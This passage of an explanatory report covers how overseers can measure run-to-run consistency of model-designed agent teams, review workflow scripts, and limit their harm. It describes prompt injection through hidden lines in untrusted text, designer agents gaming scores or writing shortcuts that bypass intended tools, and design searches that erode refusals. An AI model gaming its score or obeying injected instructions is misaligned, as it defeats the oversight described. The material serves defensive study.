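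An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so an overseer has to read this measure alongside the success rate. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs. One solves the same 60% of tasks every time and scores 1, while the other has a 60% chance of solving each task on any run and scores 0.04. The overseer can give the tasks the first agent fails to a person, but cannot tell in advance which of the second agent's answers will be wrong.

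The measure also comes out too high when there are few runs. With K runs per task, it exceeds the true value by 4p(1 − p)/K on average. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but with five runs its expected score is 0.2. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable. Older scores also need checking because an early preprint by Rabanser and colleagues contained a mistake in this calculation, which they have since corrected.

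Two measures compare trajectories, the sequences of actions that an agent takes. For every pair of runs of the same task, one compares how often each type of action occurred, and the other compares the order:

distributional consistency = 1 − average JSD(q, q′)

sequence consistency = 1 − average [edit distance(a, a′) / length of the longer sequence].

Here q and q′ are the shares of each action type in the two runs, and a and a′ are the sequences of actions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far q and q′ differ by averaging their divergences from their midpoint. It is 0 when they are the same. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. If one run is "search, read, write" and another is "read, search, write", the mix of actions is identical, so distributional consistency is 1. Turning one sequence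 into the other takes two replacements, so sequence consistency is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

The last measure, resource consistency, covers cost, time and the number of calls:

resource consistency = exp(−average coefficient of variation).

If successful runs cost $1 on average with a standard deviation of $0.50, and cost is the only resource counted, the score is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61.

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. It attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

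Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably do better on both sets of tasks. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run, but the order varied much more, a pattern that Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". Token and compute use also varied widely, especially on the general-assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs can differ more.

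These results cover only single agents, and each set of tasks was run with only one surrounding program. The temperature setting may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. Still, an overseer has no good reason to assume that a more capable model will be more consistent between runs.

Some variation between runs is harmless. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The tools always gave the same reply to the same input. The order in which agents used tools had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, measured with the same edit-distance formula that Rabanser and colleagues used. The details agents passed to the tools, such as dates and search words, had an average overlap of 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final replies matched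 word for word.

Differences in the sequence of tools predicted failure. Where the sequences were most alike, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where they were least alike. Differences in details had no significant relation to success. The models are now old, and the link is a correlation that hard tasks may explain by causing both varied sequences and failures. But it suggests that an overseer should compare which steps a team took before comparing what it wrote. Sixty per cent of the first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps, so an overseer can find most of them with little work by checking those steps.

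### Comparing the teams themselves

The measures of Rabanser and colleagues don't cover which agents were in a team or how they were connected. Two simple extensions can. One compares the sets of roles R and R′ in two runs:

role overlap = number of roles in both R and R′ / number of roles in either.

The other does the same for connections, where each connection is a pair of roles, the sender and the receiver:

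connection overlap = number of connections in both runs / number of connections in either.

Both use the same kind of overlap that Yagubyan used for the details passed to tools. With more than two runs, the overseer averages over all pairs of runs.

Suppose that in one run of the route-handler task, a reader passes its notes on the shared code to the checkers, the checkers report to reviewers, and the reviewers report to a reporter. In another run, the designer model leaves out the reviewers, and the checkers report straight to the reporter. Across both runs there are four different roles, and the runs share three of them, so role overlap is 0.75. There are also four different connections, but the runs share just the one from reader to checkers, so connection overlap is 0.25.

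Role overlap would be 1 if the second run had kept all four roles but started only 20 checkers and 20 reviewers instead of 40 of each. The overseer can detect this difference in team size by counting agents instead of roles. For each role, they compare the number of agents in the two runs, then divide the sum of the smaller numbers by the sum of the larger ones. Here that gives 42/82, or 0.51.

An overseer should not treat these extensions as predictions of failure, because they only describe differences. Losing the reporter would lower role overlap as much as losing the reviewers, though it matters much less for catching mistakes. The overseer should therefore also record how often each run met the fixed requirements, such as one reviewer for every handler. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) proposes a more elaborate way to compare whole trajectories, adapted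 from a method for judging whether two situations lead to equivalent futures. However, an overseer can calculate the simple overlaps by hand.

### How much of the variation comes from the design

When a model writes a new team for each run, the variance of the results has two parts:

total variance = average variance within designs + variance between designs.

Suppose the designer model writes one of three designs for the route-handler task. A run succeeds if the team finds every missing access check and reports no false positives.

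| Design | Chance that the model writes it | Success rate | Variance within the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

The overall success rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.74. The average variance within designs is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.156. The variance between designs is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.74)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.74)² + 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.74)² = 0.0364. The total variance is 0.1924, and differences between designs account for about 19% of it.

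Freezing one design removes only the variance between designs. The variance within the frozen design remains, and it may be higher or lower than the average across designs. If the overseer freezes A, the success rate rises to 0.9 and the variance falls to 0.09. If they freeze C, the success rate falls to 0.4 and the variance rises to 0.24, which is more than when the model wrote a new team each time. Even freezing B would give a slightly lower success rate and slightly higher variance than writing a new team each time. An overseer who freezes the first design the model writes has a 50% chance of getting B or C, so they need to test several designs before freezing one.

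To measure the two parts, the overseer has to run each of several designs more than once. The variance within designs comes from comparing runs of the same design. The success rates of the designs will also differ by chance, so the variance between designs is smaller than it first appears. With n runs per design,

variance between measured success rates ≈ variance between designs + average variance within designs / n.

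With ten runs per design, the measured rates in this example would have a variance of about 0.0364 + 0.0156 = 0.052. The overseer would subtract the 0.0156. The overseer could not separate the two parts with only one run per design.

### Different steps, same result

Sochat and Milroy (2026), in *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows*, asked an agent running a Google Gemini model to design and carry out a genetics analysis 21 times. The task was to find where DNA samples differ from a reference genome. The agent received the data and the goal, but no list of steps. They compared its results with those of a human-written workflow.

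The agent built a workflow in 20 of the 21 runs. These workflows had between 3 and 11 steps, and 10 different layouts when compared by step name. Sochat and Milroy also grouped the steps by what they did, such as matching DNA fragments to the reference genome or sorting them. This left seven different sequences of operations, or five different sets if order is ignored. One operation had six different names.

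The scientific results varied much less. Nineteen runs produced a usable list of differences, and 18 of those lists matched the reference exactly. In the remaining run, the agent added an unrequested quality filter that removed 230 correct entries.

Sochat and Milroy report a 95% success rate (18 of 19 usable results). An overseer should count all 21 runs, because a team that produces nothing has also failed. That lowers the rate to 86% (95% confidence interval roughly 65% to 95%). The study covers a single agent, one model and a well-known type of analysis, so a team that invents its own roles may vary more. The agent also wrote each workflow while running it, so the study can't separate differences in design from differences in running the same design.

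A team can be reproducible even if its role names change between runs. An "access auditor" in one run and a "permission checker" in another may have the same tools, read the same files and return the same findings. Two agents called "reviewer" can also do different work, such as when one reads the code and the other reads only the checker's summary. An overseer should therefore group roles by their instructions, tools, inputs and outputs before calculating role overlap.

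Roles that change from one task to another are even weaker evidence. Planning a security system and auditing a web service should need different roles, so even a perfectly repeatable designer model would choose different ones for each. Dochkina's thousands of role names come from many tasks, so they can't show how much a team would change if it repeated the same task. Users may also want variety. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time.

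In the genetics study, the results varied less between runs than the steps did. But a steady average can hide individual results that change from run to run. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system in which three permanent agents plan and monitor the work and create other agents for each task. Khurana ran it three times with each of three models, using the same 100 database questions and a temperature of zero.

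| Model | Correct in runs 1, 2 and 3 | Always correct | Always wrong | Changed between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56, 51, 50 | 38 | 41 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 60, 60, 64 | 49 | 29 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68, 70, 70 | 65 | 28 | 7 |

(The GPT-4o figures contain a small error. The totals require 43 correct answers from the 21 questions that changed, but each of those can have been correct at most twice.)

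The totals moved by only a few points, and Khurana concludes that a single run is representative to within about four points. That conclusion is fair for the total but not for individual questions. DeepSeek-3.2 got 60 questions right in each of its first two runs, yet Khurana's results by question type show that at least four answers changed from right to wrong and at least four from wrong to right. *StructureClaw* (2026) reports the same pattern in structural engineering. Success rates in three batches of runs differed by only 0.85 percentage points, but individual cases often succeeded in one batch and failed in another.

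Khurana calls a question deterministic if its outcome was the same in all three runs. This overstates how predictable the system is, because a team that succeeds 90% of the time will succeed in all three runs 73% of the time. He also reports only outcomes, so we can't tell whether answers changed because the system created different agents or because similar agents did different work.

### How many runs an overseer needs

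Researchers often run each test only once. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and agent program on 107 planning and scheduling tasks, running one combination three times and the others once. The best passed 35.51% of the tasks and the next best 34.58%, a difference of one task. Given how much Khurana's totals varied between runs, such a ranking could easily change if someone repeated the test.

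An overseer who mainly fears an occasional serious failure can start from the chance of seeing it at all. If a team fails in a share f of its runs, and the runs are independent, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f), rounded up.

Seeing at least one failure with 95% probability takes 29 runs for a team that fails one run in ten, 59 for one that fails one in 20, and 299 for one that fails one in 100. With only five runs, a team that fails one run in ten has a 59% chance of showing no failure.

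Measuring the success rate itself can take more runs. To estimate it to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, an overseer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

If the true rate is about 0.9, a margin of 10 percentage points takes 35 runs and a margin of 5 points takes 139. (The formula is approximate, especially when the rate is close to 0 or 1.)

For the route-handler audit, suppose the company has frozen the template and wants to rule out a failure rate above 5%. It runs the ten-handler test 59 times. If every run finds all the missing checks without false reports, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate on this test is below about 5%. If any run fails, the company has not met this standard and would need to fix the team or run more tests.

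Each test needs 22 agents: one to read the shared code, ten checkers, ten reviewers and a reporter. The 59 tests use 1,298 agents, about as many as 16 full audits. That may be too many for a team whose report engineers will check anyway, but reasonable for a team that changes access rules without asking anyone. Rabanser and colleagues likewise argue that agents acting without human review need to be more reliable.

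The company should count these as 59 results, not 590, because the handlers in one run are not independent. If the first agent misreads the shared code, all ten checkers may make the same mistake. The company should also spread the runs over several days, because server load and other conditions may hardly change within an hour. Even then, the result applies only to this model, these settings and handlers like the ten in the test.

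If a model writes a new team for every audit, the number of designs matters more than the number of runs. In the example with designs A, B and C, the model writes C one time in five, so the overseer needs 14 designs for a 95% chance of seeing C at least once. With d designs and n runs of each,

variance of the measured success rate = variance between designs / d + average variance within designs / (d × n).

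Suppose the overseer can do 100 runs. Testing two designs with 50 runs each gives a standard error of about 14 percentage points, because both designs might happen to be good or bad. Testing 50 designs with two runs each reduces the standard error to about 5 points. It also lets the overseer separate the variation between designs from the variation within them.

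## Inspecting a model-written design before it runs

An overseer can learn from repeated tests that a designer model writes a bad design one time in five, but not whether a particular design is bad. A person or a program has to inspect that design to find out, which requires a pause between writing it and running it.

Claude Code's dynamic workflows allow such a pause. Claude writes the script in JavaScript, and another program, the runtime, saves it to a file and executes it. The file therefore contains the loops and the instructions for handling results before the first agent starts, and anyone with access to it can read them.

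### Who approves the script

The command-line version of Claude Code shows the user the planned phases of the run and asks whether to start. The user can agree, refuse or open the script first. Approving from the list of phases alone is quick, but the list shows little of what the script will do. A phase titled "Audit routes" would look the same whether the script reported failed checkers or dropped them.

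Whether the question appears at all depends on the permission mode, a setting for how much Claude Code may do without asking. Anthropic gave these rules in its documentation as of October 2026:

| Permission mode | When Claude Code asks the user to approve a workflow |
|---|---|
| Manual, or accept edits | Before every run, unless the user has turned the question off for that workflow in that project |
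| Auto | Before the first launch only, and never while the "ultracode" setting is on |
| Bypass permissions | Never |
| Non-interactive runs (`claude -p`) and programs built on the Agent SDK | Never |

(Ultracode lets Claude decide for itself when a task needs a workflow. Non-interactive runs are those that another program starts, for example on a schedule.)

The choice between manual and auto mode matters most for new designs. In manual mode, users can turn off the approval prompt only for workflows they run by name, such as saved ones, so Claude Code still asks about every newly written script. In auto mode, one approval covers all later launches, including those of scripts Claude has not yet written. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* recommends auto mode for workflows, so users who follow this advice may see only the first script.

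In a non-interactive run, nobody sees the question asking for approval to launch, so permission must come from somewhere else, such as a rule that allows one saved workflow by name or a program the organization wrote to decide. An overseer can use the rule to limit scheduled jobs to workflows that someone has read. Administrators can also turn workflows off for the whole organization.

The runtime enforces its limits in every mode. By default, up to 16 agents can run at once, and users can set this limit anywhere from 1 to 256. The runtime also caps each run at 1,000 agents and rejects any list of more than 4,096 items. A script that starts one agent for each of 1,500 files would therefore pass the list limit but hit the agent cap. Because that cap applies to each run, a single request can exceed it. With ultracode on, one request can lead to several workflows in a row, and three workflows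 could start up to 3,000 agents. Claude Code normally shows a warning when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or its projected use passes 1.5 million tokens, but the run continues.

### Reading the route-audit script line by line

Anthropic's sample script for auditing route handlers takes only a minute to read, but it contains several faults that a reviewer could miss.

The script begins with a block that names the workflow and describes it as an audit of "every route handler". Nothing later in the script ensures that the audit covers every handler.

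The next statement, which starts with `const found = await agent(`, creates one agent and waits for its answer. The agent's instruction is "List every .ts file under src/routes/." A schema, which describes the form the answer must take, requires a field named `files` that holds a list of text strings.

Until this agent returns its list of files, a reviewer can tell only that the team will have 1 + n agents, where n is the number of files on the list. If the list has 40 files, the team will have 41 agents.

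The schema checks the form of the list but not whether it is complete. A list of 38 files would pass, leaving two handlers unchecked, and so would an empty list. The instruction also leaves out handlers in other folders or in files that don't end in ".ts". Anthropic says Claude tends to stop early on long tasks, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. Workflows are meant to counter this by giving each agent a small job, but this one relies on a single agent to make the whole list.

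The third statement, `pipeline(found.files, file => ...)`, creates the checkers. It starts one agent per file and puts the file's path into the instruction "Audit ${file} for missing authentication checks." A checker that takes "authentication" literally would look only for a login, not for whether the customer is allowed to see the invoice. The statement also doesn't specify a format for the answer, so a checker's reply may not name the file it read.

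The last line is `return audits.filter(Boolean)`. When a checker fails, `pipeline` puts `null`, JavaScript's value for "nothing", in its place. A checker fails if the user stops it, if it hits an unrecoverable error, or if it stalls on all six attempts the runtime allows. `filter(Boolean)` then removes every `null`, along with any empty reply. The remaining results move up to fill the gaps, so a result's position no longer shows which file it belongs to.

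Suppose there are 40 handlers, the first agent lists 38, and three checkers fail. The script returns 35 reports, and nothing in the output shows that there should have been 40. If the list is empty or every checker fails, the script returns an empty list, which a hurried reader could mistake for a clean result. If the first agent stalls on every attempt, the whole run ends with an error, which is much easier to notice.

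A corrected version takes the list of files as input and returns one row for each of them:

```javascript
export const meta = {
  name: 'audit-access',
  description: 'Check each listed handler and report unfinished checks',
}

const files = args.files
if (files.length < 1 || files.length > 400) {
  throw new Error(`Expected 1 to 400 files, got ${files.length}`)
}

const results = await pipeline(files, path =>
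  agent(`Read ${path}. Report any request it answers without first
confirming who sent it and what they may see or change.`, { label: path }),
)

const report = files.map((path, i) => ({
  path,
  status: results[i] ? 'answered' : 'NOT CHECKED',
  finding: results[i],
}))

return {
  expected: files.length,
  notChecked: report.filter(row => row.status === 'NOT CHECKED').length,
  report,
}
```

An ordinary command can list the files, and the user passes that list to the saved workflow through its input, `args`. The script stops with an error if the list is empty or unexpectedly long. `files.map` then goes through the original list instead of the results, so a file whose checker failed still gets a row, marked "NOT CHECKED". With 40 files and three failures, the answer has 40 rows and a failure count of three.

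Claude could drop a path when it passes the list to the script, so an ordinary program should compare the paths in the report with the original list after the run. "Answered" means only that a checker replied, not that the reply was correct. This version also still lacks the reviewer that the overseer's template requires for each handler.

### A checklist for reviewers

Many designs have the same types of faults as the sample script. A reviewer can look for them under five headings, and a program can do part of the checking under each.

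| What to inspect | What a program can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on agents and loops | Whether every list and loop has a numerical limit, and how large the team could become | Whether the limits suit the task and the stopping rule makes sense |
| Tools for each role | Which tools each agent can use | Whether the agent's job requires them |
| Untrusted text and powerful actions | Whether text from outside can reach an agent that can change files, send messages or spend money | Which sources to trust, and how much harm a false message could do |
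| Failures | Whether every item ends with a result or an error | Whether the remaining results are enough to act on |
| Independence of reviewers | Whether a separate agent reviews each result, and what it receives | Whether that agent would notice the first agent's mistakes |

Loops need particular care because a stopping rule can look safer than it is. One of Anthropic's sample requests is for a workflow that fixes programming errors until none remain or until two rounds in a row make no progress. If progress means that the number of errors falls to a new low, a run that starts with 100 errors must end within 200 rounds. If progress means that the code has changed, the loop could alternate between two wrong versions until it reaches the limit on agents. No program can determine for every possible script whether it will stop, but a program can reject any loop without a maximum number of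 rounds.

The script alone may not show what tools the agents have, so a reviewer also has to see the user's settings. The sample script names no tools, and its agents follow the permission rules in those settings. The checkers it starts could therefore be limited to reading files on one computer but able to delete them on another.

Untrusted text is dangerous because it can contain instructions. A customer's support request might include a hidden line that tells the agent to email the customer database to a stranger. Anthropic suggests a "quarantine", in which agents that read public content cannot take powerful actions and other agents take them. However, the acting agents still receive what the reading agents wrote, which can include the hidden instruction. Limiting the reading agent's output to a narrow schema reduces this risk. For example, if the agent can return only a ticket number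 and one of four categories, there is hardly any room for an instruction.

Untrusted text can also start a team. In earlier versions of Claude Code, a comment on a proposed code change could launch a workflow if it contained the word "ultracode" and a connected service passed it into the session. Anthropic has since changed the keyword to work only in prompts that a person types.

A reviewer should check whether each step is safe to repeat, because the runtime restarts a stalled agent up to five times. The new attempt has no memory of the old one, but any changes the old one made to files stay in place. Restarting is harmless for a checker that only reads files, but an agent that adds a line to each file might add it twice.

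A separate reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the checker. Anthropic warns that Claude tends to prefer its own results when judging them, which is one reason to use a separate agent. Suppose a checker overlooks 10% of missing access checks. If the reviewer also overlooks 10%, independently of the checker, together they overlook 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If the same misleading code comment fools them both, so that the reviewer overlooks half of what the checker did, they overlook 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. A program can confirm that the reviewer receives both the code and the checker's summary, but it can't determine how often the two will make the same mistake.

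### What programs can verify

Programmers have long used static checking to look for faults in software without running it. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agent teams. Its program reads designs from four widely used agent frameworks and converts each into a graph. The nodes are steps, such as a model call, a tool or a human approval, and the arrows show which step can follow which.

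In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Urgent emails still go out, so a test with only urgent emails would miss the fault. The static check finds the dead end and prints the path that leads to it. Five other checks test whether a run can reach every exit, whether it can get stuck in a loop, whether branches have the right type, whether tool steps declare their tools and whether the design includes human approval.

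The basic check for human approval is weak because it only looks for an approval step somewhere in the graph. A team could pass even though its route to the payment tool avoids that step. An optional, stricter check removes all the approval steps and searches again from the start. If the search still reaches the payment tool, the team can pay without approval. An overseer who relies on human approval needs the stricter check.

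Xavier and colleagues tested the program on 18 designs that they had built themselves. It found structural defects in 27% of them, and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval. The researchers chose the designs to test the program, so these figures do not show how common such faults are in real companies. The program's speed is a more useful result for an overseer. Checking a graph of up to 5,000 steps took less than a second, so an organization could check every new design. Xavier and colleagues have not tested whether an attacker could build a harmful design that passes all six checks.

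The method would not have caught the main fault in the route-audit script. Even if that script could be converted into a graph, the graph would be a simple sequence with no dead ends. Results go missing because of how the last line handles data, which a graph of steps doesn't represent.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks more of a design's meaning by using Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. The method gives each step conditions that must hold before it and conditions that should hold after it. Lean then checks that earlier steps establish everything later steps need. For example, it can find a step that reads a field no earlier step has filled in.

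Every such proof rests on an assumption about the language model:

if the conditions before a step hold, the model can carry out the step so that the conditions after it hold.

For the route audit, this assumption covers what might go wrong. If the condition after the first step is "the list contains every handler", Lean can prove that every handler gets a checker, but only by assuming that the agent made a complete list. A weaker condition, such as "the answer is a list of text strings", is much safer to assume, but the proof then no longer rules out missing handlers. A language model also writes the conditions from the steps' instructions, so a person has to confirm that the conditions express what the overseer cares about.

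Workflows that passed the check produced better results when Wang and colleagues tested five models on 50 hard programming problems and 100 questions about AI research papers. They outperformed workflows that failed by 14.80% on average on the programming problems and by 9.07% on the questions. Passing workflows may also have been better written in other ways, which could explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues point out that a workflow can fail the check and still produce correct answers.

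### Kimi Agent Swarm and Confucius

Static checks need a complete design, which some systems don't have before they run. In Moonshot AI's Kimi Agent Swarm, a lead model called the orchestrator creates agents while it works. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes the two tools the orchestrator uses, one that creates an agent from a name and written instructions and another that assigns the agent a task. The orchestrator might create three agents, then add a fourth based on their results.

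The Kimi Team trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns the highest reward:

reward = λ₁ × reward for creating parallel agents + λ₂ × share of subtasks finished + quality of the final result.

The reward for parallel agents keeps the orchestrator from giving all the work to one agent. The reward for finished subtasks discourages the orchestrator from creating agents with pointless jobs just to collect the parallel reward. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, until only the quality of the result is rewarded. Nothing in the formula rewards a team that people can easily follow.

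People wrote *MetaGPT*'s plan, so an overseer can read why each role exists. In a model-written design, the reasons lie in the orchestrator's training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls Kimi the most openly documented industrial system of this type, but says the public material is not enough to reproduce the training.

According to Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the system can run up to 300 agents at once and make more than 4,000 tool calls in a single task. Users can watch the agents in real time, but the page lists no step for approving the team before it runs, so an agent may finish before a user has read its instructions.

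An overseer can inspect the limits around the team in advance. In the Kimi Team's test configuration, the tool for creating agents has no field for choosing their tools. An agent's role is therefore set only by its instructions, which makes it a "soft" limit in Zhou and colleagues' sense. Having no choice of tools makes the agents' powers easier to predict, but it also means the orchestrator can't give fewer tools to an agent that reads untrusted pages. The Kimi Team also limited steps. In one test, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each agent it created could take up to 100.

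The Kimi Team has released the K2.5 model publicly, so an organization that runs its own copy could inspect the agent team one agent at a time. A program could hold each request to create an agent until it had checked the instructions and the current number of agents. This would slow the run down, and a program would still be poor at judging the instructions.

*Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) moves the approval earlier. It describes a designer model that builds single agents for later use, but the same procedure could apply to teams. A developer first explains in plain language what the agent should do, for instance reorganize code with read-only access to production settings. The designer model responds with a form for specifying which code the agent may work on, its safety limits and tools, and the tests it must pass. The model writes the instructions and connects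 the tools only after the developer confirms this specification.

A specification is shorter than a script and uses terms the user already knows, so people can probably judge it better. But the user confirms it before the design exists. The designer model then tests the new agent and revises it until it reaches its target scores, and it can add new tool programs along the way. An overseer should therefore have a program compare the finished agent with the specification, and should ask for a second approval if, say, a tool with write access was added after the first approval.

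### The dispute over auditing generated code

Researchers disagree about how well people can audit model-written designs. Hu and colleagues argue that automated design can make agents safer because explicit workflows offer "greater controllability and auditability". El and colleagues warn that such systems are "difficult to audit or control prior to deployment", but neither group tested its claim.

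The two claims are partly about different stages. Hu and colleagues have in mind a finished program, which people can read line by line, while El and colleagues are concerned about an automated loop that keeps generating and running complex systems without checks. The search that Hu and colleagues describe has to run each candidate design to score it, and the meta agent may repair a design up to five times after errors. Reading the winning design at the end can't prevent harm that an earlier candidate caused during the search. Because of this risk, Hu and colleagues ran all generated code in isolated environments and inspected it by hand. Manual inspection is realistic for a search with 25 or 30 rounds, but much less so for a service that writes a new design for every request.

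Even a finished program can have misleading names. The meta agent called one of its designs "Structured Multimodal Feedback Loop", although the search that produced it used only written mathematics questions. Hu and colleagues replaced another name because it was confusing. A reviewer who relies on the names of designs and roles may approve something quite different from what the code does.

Kumar and colleagues consider fixed workflows much easier to understand and predict than dynamic ones, but they concede that their own methods can undo this advantage by writing shortcuts that bypass the intended tools. They leave auditing such workflows to later research. A programmer could read any single line of a long shortcut but would struggle to predict how the whole shortcut would handle an unusual question.

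A program can easily find this fault, though, by counting calls to the approved tools and rejecting any workflow that makes none. Generated code is therefore easiest to audit when it is short, when someone has stated in advance what it must contain, and when a program checks those requirements before a person reads it.

It is still unclear how many faults human reviewers catch in practice. An overseer could measure this in their own organization by planting known faults in generated scripts, such as a line that drops failed results, and counting how many the reviewers find in the time they normally have. If reviewers find only half, the approval step offers much less protection than it seems to.

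### When designs arrive faster than people can read

If a company's engineers start 60 new workflows a day and a careful review of each takes ten minutes, reviewing them all would take ten hours, more than one person's working day. Reviewers would probably start approving scripts after reading only the list of phases.

A script can be far smaller than the work it directs. Anthropic describes how an engineer used workflows to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewing agents for each file, and produced about 750,000 lines of code in eleven days. A person who reads 500 lines an hour would need 1,500 hours to read the result. People could realistically read the scripts that directed the agents, but agents and automated tests had to do most of the code checking. A fault in how such a script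 assigns reviewers or handles failures would affect thousands of lines that no person reads.

An overseer can reserve human review for the designs that could do the most damage. A program could approve scripts whose agents can only read files, whose lists and loops have limits, and whose output accounts for every item. People would read every script that can change files, send messages or spend money. In Claude Code, an organization can have its own program run just before a workflow starts, and this program can approve the launch even in non-interactive runs.

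People should also read a random sample of the scripts that the program approves. If 5% of approved scripts have a serious fault and a reviewer reads 20, the chance of the sample including at least one faulty script is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. When the reviewer finds a fault, the company can add a check for that type. The method depends on the reviewer recognizing the fault, and it finds some problems only after the script has run, so it suits designs that can do little harm.

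The runtime stores the script of every run, so a reviewer can also save time by comparing a new script with an approved version and reading only the lines that differ. A small difference can still matter a great deal, since adding `.filter(Boolean)` to the last line is enough to hide every failed checker.

A second model could read every script at little cost. It would be useful for flagging possible problems, such as an instruction to do less than the task requires. It is a poor choice for giving final approval to powerful designs, especially if it is the same model that wrote them, because it may overlook the same things twice.

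Dividing a run into stages lets people know more about what they are approving. Claude Code does not let a script pause to ask the user a question, so Anthropic advises running each stage as a separate workflow when people need to sign off between stages. For the route handlers, the first workflow would have one agent read the shared code and report how the service checks access. An engineer would confirm that report, and an ordinary program would list the handler files. The second workflow would start 40 checkers, 40 reviewers and one reporter. Whoever approves it would know that the team has 81 agents and which file each checker will read. No one could learn either fact from Anthropic's sample script before it ran.

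## Limiting the harm that model-written agent code can do

An engineer who approves that second workflow knows which agents will run, but the approval doesn't limit what those agents can do. If a checker has a tool for deleting files, it may delete one by mistake. An overseer therefore also needs limits on what running code can access, change and spend, and these limits must hold even when the review has missed something.

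### Which risks a model-written design adds

Teams that people design carry most of the same risks, usually in a milder form.

| Risk | In a fixed team | When a model writes the design |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive mistakes | An agent may delete or overwrite something | New code also decides which agents act, on what and how often |
| Runaway agents and cost | The number of agents is fixed, but one agent can still repeat itself | A loop can keep starting agents until something outside it intervenes |
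| Inherited rights | People can set the rights of each role in advance | Roles that nobody foresaw may get every right the user has |
| Tuning to a score | People revise the plan slowly and usually know why | A search tries many designs and keeps whatever scores highest |
| Lost safety | A change of plan or model can cause it | Any round of a search can cause it, without a step that looks unsafe |
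| Reused flaws | The plan repeats its flaw on every task | A program may save and reuse a flaw that no person has seen |

Hu and colleagues think the code in their search is very unlikely to do anything openly malicious, but they warn that it could still be destructive because the model is not capable enough or not well enough aligned with what people want. They describe no actual case. For example, a script that should clear out temporary files might build the wrong path and delete the folder above them. People make this mistake too, but a fixed team's script has usually run many times before, while a newly written one may run for the first time on the real files.

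Runaway creation, which can't happen in a fixed team, is the risk that comes closest to being new. Suppose a script starts one checker for every suspicion, and each checker reports two more suspicions. Starting from one suspicion, the script will have started 1,023 agents after nine rounds of doubling, even though each agent did what it was asked.

Inherited rights matter more as teams get larger. If each agent has a chance p of deleting something important, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of n agents does so is

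1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in 1,000, this chance is 0.5% for five agents, 7.9% for the 82 agents of the route-handler template, and 55% for the 802 agents that a service with 400 handlers would need. If the agents cannot delete files, the chance is zero however many there are.

### Designs tuned to a score

A search that keeps the highest-scoring design will keep it even if it earned its score through a shortcut, as in Kumar and colleagues' experiment. One protection is to deny the designer model access to the answers and the scoring program. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around this separation. A coding agent gets 12 or 24 hours to write another agent for one of five kinds of task: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming contests, software repair and command-line work.

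The system uses two containers, which are isolated environments with their own files. The coding agent writes its program in the first. The second holds the answers, runs each submitted program on a set of development questions and reports which ones it got right. The final test uses different questions, which the second container scores only for a caller with a secret key. The testers supply that key after the building time ends. All the submitted program's calls to a language model pass through the second container, which counts them against a quota.

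An auditing model flagged five runs for trying to game the score. None of them raised its test score, although answers to development questions leaked in one case. An overseer can set up similar safeguards by storing the answers to the ten-handler test where the designer model can't read them, and by holding back some handlers for a final test. These steps don't help if the test is a poor match for the real task.

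The models could not yet design agents reliably. Lu and colleagues tested 39 combinations of model and task type, with three runs of each. Five beat the average of the human-built agents, four with Claude models and one with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Two of the five won by very small margins (0.744 against 0.733 in mathematics and 0.557 against 0.555 in programming contests). The count would probably be higher with the best models of late 2026. On software repair, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.609, compared with 0.443 for Opus 4.6 and 0.637 for the better human-built agent.

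The variation between runs is more worrying for an overseer than the averages. A third of the combinations had a standard deviation above 0.1, while that of the human-built agents never exceeded 0.053. Given the same science task three times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote agents that scored 0.565, 0.585 and zero.

### Safety lost while performance improves

A search can also make a team less safe without anyone intending it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, used AFlow to improve a workflow for programming tasks over 20 rounds, starting from a single call to Qwen2.5-72B. They then tested the first and best workflows on requests for harmful code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

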